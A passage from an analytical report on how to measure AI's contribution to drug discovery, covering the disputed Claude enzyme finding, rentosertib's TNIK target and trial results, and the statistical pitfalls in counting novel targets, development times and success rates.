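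There is also a dispute about who found the system first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had worked on it for four years, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026). Mestre kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account and told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding". He does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, but thinks it more likely that prior knowledge and human direction played a larger part in the search than it suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them.

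Dividing Mestre's four years by 21 hours gives a meaningless speed-up of about 1,700 times, because it compares years of work on a system with a single search. If Mestre is right, the Copenhagen group had already found ART and would probably have published it anyway, so AI would have brought the announcement forward only by however long the group still needed. If Mestre's finding is different, AI's contribution could be much larger. Comparing the dated drafts with Anthropic's records would help to settle whether the findings are the same, as would a full account of the instructions and information the agents received.

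The case provides some evidence that AI can speed up one step of research. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary software sorts DNA sequences by features that scientists choose in advance, so it misses oddities outside those features. Experts might notice them, but can't read billions of sequences. Records of the search show that Claude spotted the unusual repeats by looking at the DNA directly. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin who was not involved, said such systems are "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field".

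A useful test would give experts with ordinary software the same database and budget, and ask them to choose 20 candidates as well. Laboratory scientists could then study all 40 without knowing who had chosen which. The number in each set with a confirmed new function would be a much better measure of AI's contribution than the length of the search.

### Outputs that are harder to inflate

Replicated findings per researcher would be a better measure than paper counts, because it would exclude well-written papers whose results other laboratories can't reproduce. The main weakness is that repeating an experiment can take months, and few scientists want to spend that time on someone else's work. Those who do tend to choose famous or suspicious results, so an evaluator would have to select papers at random from before and after AI came into use. Scientists could also improve their score by sticking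 to safe questions, which may produce findings that are reproducible but useless.

An evaluator could count validated drug targets, those that independent experiments have confirmed, which are closer to medicine. But laboratories disagree about how much evidence is enough, and a team under pressure may lower its standard. Results in cells or mice also often don't carry over to patients. The strongest validation is a drug that works in people, but developing and testing one takes too long for an early measure.

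Preclinical candidates per scientist are the easiest of the three to count, since a company usually makes a formal decision to put a molecule into safety studies. But the company controls that decision and can double its count by accepting weaker molecules. Many companies pay contractors to make and test compounds, so dividing by their own staff overstates the productivity of those that outsource the most. It is better to divide by total research spending and to record how many candidates later pass their safety studies.

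All these outputs are much rarer than papers, so modest improvements are hard to detect. If candidates arrive independently and at random, a 20% increase stands out clearly from chance only with about 220 candidates in the earlier period and 264 in the later one. A doubling would stand out with just 12 and 24. One company could therefore notice if AI doubled its output, but detecting a 20% gain within a few years would require data from many companies that all define a candidate the same way.

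## New targets and better evidence about disease

A new drug often acts on the same target as an existing medicine, so earlier trials have shown that acting on the target helps patients. The new drug may still work better or cause fewer side effects, as zasocitinib seems to do compared with Sotyktu. A drug for a new target depends on an idea about the disease that nobody has confirmed in people. The drug may help patients for whom nothing else works if the idea is right, but otherwise it will fail, often in Phase II after years of work.

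To tell whether AI is helping researchers understand disease better, and not just design molecules, an analyst has to look at how many targets are new and how good the evidence for them is.

### Counting new mechanisms and targets

The most familiar measure of novelty is the number of first-in-class drugs, the first to reach the market with a given mechanism of action. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) counts 79 novel active substances launched worldwide in 2025, of which 30 (38%) were first-in-class. It also counts 30 that launched only in China, a different category that may overlap with the first.

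The number of first-in-class launches is hard to inflate because regulators have to approve each drug. But like any count of approvals, it responds slowly to changes in discovery, and it also varies by chance. If launches occur at random and average 30 a year, anything from about 20 to 40 in a given year is ordinary. A lasting 20% increase would take about seven years to distinguish from chance when compared with the seven years before it, while a doubling would be clear within a year.

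An analyst who wants an earlier answer can count the mechanisms in late trials that no launched drug uses yet, or the targets for which a first drug has just entered Phase I. The Phase I count responds soonest, but companies can easily inflate it by testing targets with little evidence behind them. Scannell argues in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that untried targets are plentiful and that ideas for treatments are fairly easy to propose. Researchers lack a reliable way to tell which ideas are good, especially for the hardest diseases. A rise in new targets entering trials is therefore good news only if about the same share of them as before go on to help patients.

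Whether a target counts as new also depends on the date used. No drug designed to block TYK2 was on the market when Nimbus chose that target, but one, Sotyktu, had been on sale for years by the time zasocitinib finished its trials. A target's status when a team chooses it shows how willing the team was to try something new, while its status when the drug is approved shows whether patients gained a new kind of treatment.

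### How obesity drugs inflate the novel share

The latest report in Deloitte's series on the returns and costs of drug research, *Navigating the GLP-1 boom*, covers the late-stage drugs of 20 large companies, so it leaves out most small AI companies. Deloitte calls a mechanism novel if no company has launched a drug that uses it. It calls a drug a "fast follower" if the first drug with the same mechanism was approved within the previous three years.

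Novel mechanisms accounted for 35% of the forecast value of these drugs in 2024 and 53% in 2025. But by number, drugs with novel mechanisms made up no more than 28% of the late-stage total in any year from 2021 to 2025, so the rise in value doesn't by itself show a surge of new biology.

Much of the value comes from drugs for obesity and diabetes that imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite. Companies have sold GLP-1 drugs since 2005, and many are now developing products that combine GLP-1's action with that of other hormones. A combination that nobody has launched counts as a novel mechanism, even if drugs have acted on one of its targets for 20 years. According to Deloitte, the ten most valuable novel mechanisms, mainly GLP-1 combinations, account for about 60% of the value in the novel category. That is about 32% of the value of all late-stage drugs, while all other novel mechanisms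 together account for about 21%.

The share can jump without any new science. Suppose ten drugs are in late trials, three of them have novel mechanisms, and analysts expect each of the ten to earn $1 billion a year. The novel share is 30% by number and by value. If analysts then raise their forecast for one of the novel drugs to $6 billion, the novel share of value rises to 53% (8 out of 15).

Some GLP-1 combinations may be much better than the older drugs, so their high sales forecasts may be justified. But a measure of new biology should count mechanisms rather than expected sales, and it should count combinations of known targets separately.

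### How often AI programmes pursue new targets

No reliable figure seems to exist for the share of AI programmes that pursue new targets. The closest available is the *Drug Discovery Today* count of 67 drugs with AI-discovered molecules and 24 with AI-discovered targets. The share of these drugs with an AI-discovered target is between 26%, if no drug is in both groups, and 36%, if all 24 also had AI-discovered molecules.

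Even this range doesn't answer the question. AI may pick a target that isn't new, such as one that companies already pursue in another disease. People may also find a new target themselves and then use AI to design a molecule for it.

Other evidence suggests that known targets are more common. Zasocitinib and GB-0895, two of the most advanced AI-labelled drugs, both act on the same targets as earlier medicines. Insilico Medicine (2026) writes that many AI efforts have looked for molecules against known targets or sped up existing steps, though the company has an interest in drawing this contrast with its own work. Researchers have good reason to prefer a known target, because it removes much of the risk of failure in Phase II and there is more data about it to train their software on.

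### Rentosertib

Insilico's rentosertib is the most advanced test of whether AI can find a new target. The company published a detailed account of AI's part in each step, so the drug belongs on the narrow list with evidence graded A. Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs can slow the scarring but don't reverse it.

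Insilico's scientists started with gene activity and other molecular data from the lungs of IPF patients. Their software, PandaOmics, combined these data with maps of how genes and proteins interact, and with text from papers, clinical trials and grant applications. The scientists limited the search to kinases, a family of enzymes that control other proteins by attaching a chemical tag to them. They also filtered the results for novelty and for how easily a small molecule could act on the target. A kinase called TNIK ranked first. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, dates this result to the end of 2019 (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

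A second program, Chemistry42, then designed molecules to fit TNIK. Other researchers had already worked out the enzyme's three-dimensional structure. Insilico specified where a molecule should attach and required it to reach into a deep pocket nearby, which would make it less likely to bind to similar enzymes. The first molecules bound TNIK well but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast. Further rounds of design and testing produced rentosertib. Getting from the choice of target to the preclinical candidate took about 18 months. Healthy volunteers tolerated the drug well in Phase I.

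### How new the link to TNIK was

Researchers already knew that TNIK takes part in several signalling pathways that drive scarring. A group outside Insilico had also reported that an older TNIK blocker, KY-05009, prevented a change in human lung cancer cells that resembles an early step in fibrosis. But nobody had studied TNIK as a target for treating IPF. The software seems to have picked out a neglected lead. This is less impressive than discovering unknown biology, but still useful because the literature contains far more leads than anyone can follow.

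TNIK's novelty was also partly a result of the settings. If the novelty filter had been off, or a different protein family had been selected, another target might have ranked first. Insilico had tested its ranking method by training it on older data and checking whether it could predict which targets the drug industry would later take up. Success on that test shows that the software can predict which targets companies will choose, but companies often choose targets that fail.

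Newer laboratory work supports the choice. In *TRAF2 regulates the progression of pulmonary fibrosis through β-catenin-Snail signaling pathway*, researchers damaged the lungs of mice with radiation, and the mice given KY-05009 developed significantly less scarring. KY-05009 is a different molecule from Insilico's, so the benefit is less likely to depend on something peculiar to that one, although this evidence comes from mice.

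### The 71-patient trial

In the Phase IIa trial, researchers randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to a placebo or one of three doses of rentosertib: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and patients could continue their usual medicines. The main aim was to assess safety. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, which falls as IPF gets worse.

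Patients on 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 mL (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 mL), while those on placebo lost an average of 20.3 mL (95% confidence interval −116.1 to 75.6 mL). A confidence interval is roughly the range of true averages that would fit the data. Xu and colleagues (2025) reported the trial in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*.

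The difference between the groups is about 119 mL, with a rough range of −11 to 249 mL when the two intervals are combined. The true benefit could therefore be very large or zero. The 60 mg group was also the best of three, and the best of several small groups tends to look better than it is, although Insilico reports that the benefit rose with the dose.

Buntz (2025) describes further problems in *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*. Only 12 of the 18 patients on the top dose completed treatment, and seven participants in the trial stopped because of liver injury. If patients who were doing badly were more likely to leave, the average for those who remained would be too favourable. Twelve weeks is also a short time in a disease that progresses over years.

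Some summaries make the result sound stronger than it was. *ERS Congress 2025*, a review of conference highlights, says the treatment group gained 188 mL, but that figure comes from a subgroup and is almost twice the average for the top dose. The trial's 71 patients were too few to establish efficacy, yet *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the trial, describes the drug's safety and efficacy as favourable.

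Rentosertib's early result is promising, but other experimental drugs for IPF have had similar results, so it doesn't yet set the AI-chosen target apart from the others. The conference review also covers buloxibutid, which acts on a different target. Over 36 weeks, patients who took it gained 23 mL on average, while the control group lost 114 mL. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes a Phase II trial in which another drug, bexotegrast, slowed the loss of lung capacity, but its developer, Pliant Therapeutics, abandoned a larger trial in 2025 over safety.

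### What Phase III can settle

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose in its Phase III trial of rentosertib. The company plans to give 320 patients either the drug or a placebo once a day for 52 weeks. Respiratory Therapy reports that the trial will take place at 47 centres in China and its main measure will be the yearly decline in forced vital capacity. The trial will have more than four times as many patients as Phase IIa and last more than four times as long.

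According to Proffitt, Insilico expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028 and have first results in December 2029. It hopes for approval in September 2030, almost 11 years after the software picked TNIK. Zhavoronkov says AI speeds up the work before trials, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic."

A good result would show that a target chosen with AI can lead to a useful medicine. It would be weaker evidence that the reasoning about TNIK was correct. In laboratory tests, rentosertib blocked TNIK more strongly than any other enzyme, but at higher concentrations it also blocked several others involved in scarring, including a receptor for TGF-β, one of the main signals that drive it. Blocking those other enzymes could account for part of the benefit. Insilico's scientists saw similar effects when they reduced the amount of TNIK in lung cells without using the drug,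 which supports the reasoning about TNIK.

This problem isn't unique to AI. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Lubroth quotes him as saying that "drugs don't know they are meant to have a target." Most drugs bind to more than their intended target, and the accepted explanation of how a drug works sometimes changes long after its approval.

One success or failure also can't show how often AI chooses well. If ordinary new targets succeed one time in ten, an AI method that chooses no better than usual would have a 10% chance of success with its first target. Evaluators need results from many AI-chosen targets, which will take years. In the meantime, they can judge the evidence behind each target.

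### Human genetic support

People are born with different versions of many genes. If those with a less active version of a gene are less likely to develop a disease, a drug that blocks the gene's protein may have a similar effect. For example, people with an inactive copy of the gene PCSK9 have low cholesterol and fewer heart attacks. Companies later developed PCSK9 blockers that lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks.

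In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024), Minikel and colleagues compared pairs of drug targets and diseases with and without genetic evidence linking them. Pairs with this evidence were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market. The advantage varied between areas of medicine and grew with the researchers' confidence that they had identified the right gene. The right gene is often hard to identify with confidence because many of the DNA differences linked to disease lie between genes.

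Suppose 10% of programmes succeed without genetic support and 26% succeed with it. If 10 out of 100 programmes have support, the expected number of approvals is 11.6. If AI helps companies find better targets and 30 programmes have support, the expected number rises 28% to 14.8. An evaluator could record the change in genetic support when the companies chose their targets, years before the first approval.

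The calculation assumes the additional targets are as good as the earlier ones, which may not be true if companies start to accept weaker genetic links. Genetic support may also be more common in diseases with simple causes, which could be easier to treat anyway. Scannell's essay notes that modern genetics has helped most with rare diseases caused by a single gene and much less with common ones. Genetic databases also keep growing, so the share of targets with genetic support could rise without AI. A fair test would compare AI-chosen targets with those other teams chose in the same year, for the same diseases, from the same data.

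The published case for TNIK rested mainly on gene activity in diseased lungs and on TNIK's place in networks of interacting genes. This is weaker evidence than an inherited difference that changes a person's risk of IPF. A gene may be unusually active in scarred tissue because of the scarring, in which case blocking the gene might do nothing. Inherited differences are present from birth, so the disease can't have caused them.

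### Predictive validity

Most targets and molecules also have to pass tests in cells and animals before anyone tries them in people. In Scannell's terms, these laboratory models have high predictive validity if they rank possible treatments in the same order as tests in patients would. Researchers can express predictive validity as a correlation, where 0 means the model's ranking is useless and 1 means it is perfect.

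According to Lubroth's summary of Scannell's best-known result, raising this correlation by about 0.1 can help as much as testing a hundred times as many candidates. Scannell broadly agrees and adds that the surprise is how much difference a slightly better model makes. In a simplified version of the argument, a company tests many molecules and picks the one with the highest score. If scores and benefits both follow a bell curve, the expected benefit of that molecule is its score multiplied by the correlation. The table gives the score and the expected benefit in standard deviations above the average molecule. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely molecules differ.

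| Molecules tested | Correlation with benefit in patients | Typical top score | Expected benefit of the chosen molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.24 | 0.97 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 4.38 | 1.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 3.24 | 1.30 |

Testing a hundred times as many molecules raises the top score by only about a third, because extreme scores are rare. Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 also adds a third, without any extra molecules. If the correlation is already 0.6, however, a gain of 0.1 adds only a sixth, which a company could match by testing about eight times as many molecules. Better models are therefore most valuable for diseases whose current models are poor.

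AI could help in either way. Software that designs or screens molecules increases the number of candidates, while software that learns from patients' tissue and medical records might improve the correlation. Scannell is enthusiastic about companies that start with realistic biology and use AI to get more out of it. But he warns that feeding AI data from poor models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second."

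Poor models stay in use partly because good ones are hard to profit from. Once a company publishes early trial results, competitors can see which target works and make their own drugs for it without having paid for the model. Good models also fall out of use when they succeed. Scannell argues that reliable animal tests for infections and high blood pressure led to excellent drugs, which are now cheap generics that leave little reason to develop more. Companies have moved on to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which the models are much worse.

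It is also very hard to tell whether a model has improved. An evaluator can run drugs with known results in patients through the old and new models and see which ranks them better. But to distinguish a correlation with patient results of 0.4 from one of 0.3, the evaluator would need about 600 such drugs per model, or fewer if both models rank the same ones. No single disease has nearly that many. An improvement as valuable as a hundredfold increase in screening could therefore go unnoticed until its effects appeared in trial results.

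Developers can still provide useful evidence by publishing their models' rankings of drugs before Phase II trials begin. The rankings should include other companies' drugs, because a developer's own drugs will mostly be ones that its model already ranked highly. If many developers ranked the same drugs, evaluators could combine the results across diseases and learn which kinds of model are reliable.

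## Measuring time from first idea to market

Development time is the number of years between the first idea for a drug and the day it goes on sale. Estimates depend on which events are chosen as the start and end. *Timelines of translational science* reports that the median time to a first approval is 36 years when counted from the point when research on the technology behind the drug began to grow, and 8 years when counted from the start of clinical trials.

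### Intervals with dated ends

An evaluator can avoid this confusion by splitting the total into intervals, each with a dated event at both ends.

| Interval | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | First dated record that proposes the target for the disease | The company chooses the preclinical candidate |
| Safety studies | The company chooses the preclinical candidate | The first person receives a dose |
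| Trials | The first person receives a dose | The company applies for approval |
| Review | The company applies for approval | The regulator approves the drug |

Outsiders can check most of the later dates. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* relied on the dates when companies applied to the FDA to begin human testing and to sell the drug. If the first date was missing, the researchers searched patent extension notices and the trial registry. *Expedited pathway portfolios, trial complexity, and FDA approval timelines* (2026) set a rule in advance for choosing among several possible dates, and left a drug out of any calculation for which it had no reliable date. Without a rule set in advance, an analyst can choose whichever date gives the most interesting result.

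No public record shows when discovery starts, so companies can choose the start date themselves. Suppose two companies do identical work, each spending 14 months testing whether a target matters in the disease and 16 months designing a molecule. One counts from its first experiment and reports 30 months. The other opens a formal project only after the target has passed its tests, counts from "project initiation", and reports 16 months, so it seems almost twice as fast.

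### Insilico's speed benchmark

The best-known evidence that AI shortens discovery comes from Insilico Medicine, the developer of rentosertib. The company says it took 12 to 18 months to go from starting a project to a preclinical candidate across 22 programmes, compared with a usual 2.5 to 4 years. Insilico supplied both figures, but BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* credits them to a survey report by the research company ICON, which makes them look independent.

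If both ranges are right, Insilico is between 1.7 and 4 times as fast as usual. But the benchmark covers only projects that produced a candidate. A company that abandons its slow projects early will have a short average time for the rest, whether or not it uses AI. The projects may also have started from different points, since a team that picks a well-known target can skip much of the validation.

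The usual time is also uncertain. Insilico Medicine's *Application Proof*, a 2025 draft filing for its stock-market listing, gives an average of 4.5 years for traditional methods. The figure comes from Frost & Sullivan, a consultancy Insilico hired. A chart elsewhere in the filing gives 4 to 6 years for traditional discovery and 2 to 3 years for discovery with AI. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) uses at least 5 to 6 years for the same comparison. Rentosertib's 18 months can be a small or a large speed-up, depending on which baseline is used.

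| Source of the usual time | Usual time | Speed-up for an 18-month project |
|---|---|---|
| Insilico's benchmark | 2.5 to 4 years | 1.7 to 2.7 times |
| Insilico's filing, text | 4.5 years | 3 times |
| Insilico's filing, chart | 4 to 6 years | 2.7 to 4 times |
| Hebenstreit and colleagues | 5 to 6 years | 3.3 to 4 times |

The end point varies as well. In accounts of rentosertib, the 18 months usually end with the choice of the preclinical candidate, but in the filing they end with the first human trials. Insilico's chief executive says the target was chosen at the end of 2019, and a timeline in the filing shows the molecule reaching the clinical stage in December 2021, about two years later.

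The filing also compares how long the leading drugs of different AI companies spent in Phase I. Insilico's took 12 months and Relay Therapeutics' took 33. The difference is weak evidence about either company's software, because Insilico tested its drug in healthy volunteers, while Relay works mainly on cancer, where Phase I trials usually need patients, who are harder to find.

### Looking for a fairer comparison

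A 2022 study by Jayatunga and colleagues comes closest to an outside comparison. According to Sequeira and Tsang in *Emerging Legal Terrain*, it found that AI programmes reached the preclinical phase within four years on average, compared with a conventional expectation of five to six. That is a speed-up of 1.25 to 1.5 times, much smaller than most of those in the table. Hebenstreit and colleagues also cite industry reports that AI cuts time and cost by 25–50% between initial research and the preclinical stage, which implies a speed-up of 1.3 to 2 times. AI probably shortens discovery, but these figures rely on general expectations or industry estimates rather than comparisons with similar programmes that didn't use AI.

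A company could run a much better test by pairing projects with similar targets, giving the AI tools to one project in each pair at random, and timing both from the first record of the idea. It would need to follow every project, including abandoned ones, and check whether the candidates pass their safety studies. Otherwise a team could finish early by choosing a weaker molecule.

Hebenstreit and colleagues warn that many reported speed-ups measure how much work a machine does at once, not how quickly it finishes each task. In one example, an automated chemistry system handled 16 samples in parallel and ran 688 experiments in 8 days. Chemists would have needed about half a day for each experiment, so the system got through the work roughly 40 times as fast. But if it ran around the clock with every place full, each experiment took about four and a half hours, which is no faster than a chemist.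 Such a system shortens a project only if many experiments can run side by side, and in lead optimisation chemists often need one result before they can choose the next molecule.

### Longer trials in 2025

Clinical trials across the industry as a whole show no sign yet of getting faster. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article by an IQVIA executive in Applied Clinical Trials, gives IQVIA's figures for the time from the start of Phase I to approval as 9.7 years for 2023, 8.9 for 2024 and 10 for 2025. The 2025 figure, which IQVIA (2026) describes as a median, matches the peak in 2022. Patient enrolment time rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025, and according to the IQVIA Institute, the gaps between one trial and the next grew by 3 months.

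The previous edition of the report, summarised in *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (Roland, 2025), had different figures for some of the same years.

| Measure | Edition | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of Phase I to approval, years | 2025 | 10.1 | – | 9.3 | – |
| | 2026 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| Enrolment, months | 2025 | – | 16.2 | 15.9 | – |
| | 2026 | – | – | 14.9 | 16.3 |

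From 2024 to 2025, total time rose by 1.1 years and enrolment time by 1.4 months using the new figures for 2024. Using the old figures, they rose by only 0.7 years and 0.4 months. Anyone who takes 2024 from one edition and 2025 from the other will get the wrong trend.

Chance could also account for much of the change. If 70 drugs win approval each year and their development times have a standard deviation of 3.5 years, the medians for two years would differ by 1.1 years or more about one time in seven by chance alone. To reliably detect a lasting improvement of one year, an analyst would need about 300 drugs approved before the improvement and 300 approved after it, which is more than four years of approvals on each side.

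A change in the mix of trials can also raise the average enrolment time, even if no kind of trial has slowed down. The IQVIA Institute reports that cancer trials enrolled faster but made up more of the total, which could raise the average if they take longer to enrol than other trials. Suppose cancer trials take 24 months to enrol, others take 10, and 30% of trials are for cancer. The average is 14.2 months. If cancer trials speed up to 22 months but their share rises to 45%, the average rises to 15.4 months. IQVIA also reports that trials became slightly simpler in 2025, with fewer eligibility criteria and modestly fewer participants, so greater complexity doesn't explain the longer enrolment.

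Studies also differ widely on how long drugs take to get from Phase I to approval. Sertkaya and Berger's averages imply about seven years. Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022) used FDA review documents to time successful drugs in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives their median as 8.3 years, and also gives 10.5 years for 2011–2020: 2.3 for Phase I, 3.6 for Phase II, 3.3 for Phase III and 1.3 for review. The studies cover different drugs and count time differently, so an AI company that compares its own trials with the longest of these figures can look fast even if its pace is ordinary.

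IQVIA sees a benefit from AI at small companies, but Roland describes it as an effect on success rates, "not on overall speed or efficiency".

### AI in trial paperwork, recruitment and review

AI can speed up some of the office work in trials. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), 13 trial coordinators each extracted information from two trial plans, one by correcting a spreadsheet that AI had filled in and the other by starting from an empty spreadsheet. They finished faster with AI, and the researchers describe the effect as medium to large. Because each coordinator worked both ways, differences in skill between coordinators can't explain the result.

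Saving time on a task makes a trial start sooner only if the next step was waiting for that task. Hebenstreit and colleagues note that ethics approval takes 50 to 138 days on average. If a coordinator finishes a spreadsheet a day sooner while the ethics committee is still deliberating, the trial starts on the same date.

Writing the application for human trials is more likely to hold up a project, since the company can't finish it until the safety data arrive. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) tests the hypothesis that AI would cut the time for a first draft of the written summaries of those data by more than 70%. If a draft normally takes four weeks and everything else is ready, a 70% cut would save almost three weeks. That would help a small company that is running out of money, but it is less than 1% of a ten-year path to market.

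Faster recruitment could save much more. In its filing, Insilico credits a 2018 IBM system with an 80% increase in trial enrolment, though the entry gives no comparison group. If every trial enrolled patients that much faster, enrolment would take about 9 months instead of 16.3, saving almost two years over three successive trials. A sponsor could test such a claim by giving the software to randomly chosen hospitals and comparing their monthly enrolment with that of the other hospitals. The trial's total enrolment wouldn't help, because the sponsor sets it in advance.

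Regulators are also adopting AI. Roland reports that the FDA is modernising its use of AI and that Japan's regulator has created the post of Chief AI Technology Officer. Review time is a good early measure of AI's effect because the start and end dates are recorded and are usually only about a year apart. But the FDA sets target dates for its decisions, so reviewers who save time may use it for more careful checks instead of deciding earlier.

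### Period and cohort measures

IQVIA's total is a period measure, meaning it averages over the drugs that finish in a given year. A typical drug approved in 2025 entered Phase I around 2015, so we can learn almost nothing from the 2025 figure about discovery with the AI tools of 2026. The figure could reflect an effect of AI on the last stages of development, but a small effect would be hard to detect in a ten-year total.

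A period measure can stay flat for years after a real improvement. Suppose all drugs take ten years from Phase I to approval, but those that enter Phase I from 2020 onwards take only seven. The average for drugs approved each year stays at ten years until 2027, when the drugs from 2020 are approved alongside an equal number from 2017. It is 8.5 years from 2027 through 2029 and reaches seven in 2030, a decade after the improvement began.

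Enrolment time is also a period measure, but it is much more current. A typical trial that finished enrolling patients in 2025 began enrolling them in 2023 or 2024, so software that greatly speeds up recruitment should affect the figure within about two years.

A cohort measure follows the programmes that started in the same year, so a recent cohort reflects recent tools. But the slow programmes in a recent cohort haven't finished yet. Suppose ten programmes enter Phase I in January 2010, all succeed, and they take 5, 6, 7 and so on up to 14 years. Their average is 9.5 years. Another ten programmes with the same durations start in January 2019. By the end of 2026, only those that took 5, 6 and 7 years have finished, and their average is 6 years. The younger cohort looks three and a half years faster only because its slower programmes aren't counted yet.

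The apparent difference in speed disappears when analysts compare the cohorts at the same age, because three of the ten programmes in each won approval within seven years. AI-discovered drugs are especially likely to look fast if analysts ignore age, because most of them entered trials recently. The first to win approval will be among the quickest of their cohort, so comparing them with the average for all older drugs will make AI look much faster than it is.

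### What survival analysis adds

Survival analysis makes use of unfinished programmes. Medical researchers developed it to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. If a programme has run for eight years without approval, its final development time is unknown, but it will be more than eight years.

In a hypothetical set of ten programmes that started in different years, four won approval after 5, 6, 7 and 9 years, and six are still running after 5.5, 6.5, 7.5, 8, 10 and 10 years. The four approved programmes took 6.75 years on average. The Kaplan–Meier method, the most common form of survival analysis, instead calculates a share for each approval time: of the programmes followed for at least that long, the fraction still unapproved. It then multiplies these shares together.

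| Years since Phase I began | Programmes followed for that long | Approvals | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 90% × 7/8 = 79% |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 79% × 5/6 = 66% |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 66% × 2/3 = 44% |

The estimated median is nine years, the point at which the share of programmes still waiting falls below half. That is more than two years longer than the average for the finished programmes.

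The method assumes that recent programmes will progress like earlier ones, but an evaluator of AI wants to test whether they do. Programmes from different periods should therefore have separate curves. A recent cohort's curve may stop before it reaches 50%, leaving the median unknown, but its early part can still be compared with the same part of an older curve.

Failed drugs are harder to account for. *Which experimental factors govern successful animal-to-human translation in multiple sclerosis drug development?* puts the median time from the first animal test to FDA approval at 9 years. The confidence interval starts at 7 years, but the researchers could not estimate its upper limit. They stopped following a drug when it failed and treated it like one still in trials when the study ended, as if it could have won approval later. This is a reasonable way to measure pace, but the resulting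 approval curve greatly overstates how many drugs reach patients.

A more useful figure is the share of all programmes, including failures, that win approval within a set number of years. If 4 out of 100 programmes started in 2010 won approval within seven years, and 8 out of 100 started in 2019 do, patients are getting more drugs sooner. The share can't show whether programmes became faster or failed less often, so an evaluator should also report the number of failures.

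Even large differences in time can be impossible to confirm with so few drugs. *Breast cancer drugs* reports a median of 7.8 years from the application for human testing to approval, compared with 6.9 years for other cancer drugs. This gap of almost a year could have been due to chance. In the survival analysis, the estimated approval rate for breast cancer drugs was 82% of the rate for the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 120%. An analysis of the few AI-discovered drugs in late trials would be even less certain.

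An earlier end point would give an answer sooner. By the end of 2026, every programme that entered Phase I in 2023 will have had at least three years to reach Phase II, and Phase I takes a little over two years on average. Evaluators could compare the share that started Phase II within three years with the same share for older cohorts. They should also compare drugs on similar regulatory routes. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs with accelerated approval, which can rest on early signs of benefit, finish clinical development about three years sooner.

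### The limit on compression

Even if AI makes discovery much faster, the effect on the whole path is limited. Hebenstreit and colleagues use this formula:

total time = (time AI can shorten ÷ speed-up) + time it cannot shorten.

Suppose discovery and safety studies take 5 years, and trials and review take 10. If AI cuts the first part by 70%, the total falls from 15 years to 11.5, a speed-up of 1.3 times. Even if AI cut the first part to zero, the total would still be 10 years, a speed-up of only 1.5 times.

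| Before trials | Trials and review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 1 |
| 1.5 years | 10 years | 11.5 years | 1.3 times |
| 0 years | 10 years | 10 years | 1.5 times |
| 5 years | 5 years | 10 years | 1.5 times |
| 1.5 years | 5 years | 6.5 years | 2.3 times |
| 1.5 years | 1 year | 2.5 years | 6 times |

Halving the time for trials and review saves as much as eliminating everything before them.

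Hebenstreit and colleagues apply the formula to a three-year laboratory project with 24 months of thinking and writing and 12 months of experiments. Three of the experimental months are spent waiting for biological processes, such as cell growth. If AI doubles the speed of everything else, the project takes 19.5 months. If it speeds up thinking 100 times and laboratory work 25 times, the project takes 3.6 months, a tenfold speed-up, and this waiting accounts for 83% of the remaining time. If the waiting took six months instead of three, the same AI would make the project only 5.6 times as fast. The researchers also asked eight senior biomedical scientists about the extreme speed-ups in thinking and laboratory work, and seven thought the one for running experiments was too high.

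The clinical trial stage could get shorter without any change to the science. Roland (2025) put the gaps between trials at 17 months in total, down from 32 in 2022. These gaps include the time companies take to decide whether to continue and to prepare the next trial. Eliminating them and halving the enrolment time of three successive trials would save almost three and a half years, so trials and review would take about 6.6 years instead of 10. If the work before trials took 1.5 years, the whole path would take about 8.1 years, a speed-up of 1.9 times.

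The time needed to see whether a drug works is much harder to shorten. Better software could help find patients for rentosertib's Phase III trial sooner, but each patient would still need a year of treatment. A tenfold speed-up would cut the whole path from idea to market to 18 months, about as long as the slower programmes in Insilico's benchmark take just to produce a preclinical candidate.

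## Success rates in clinical trials

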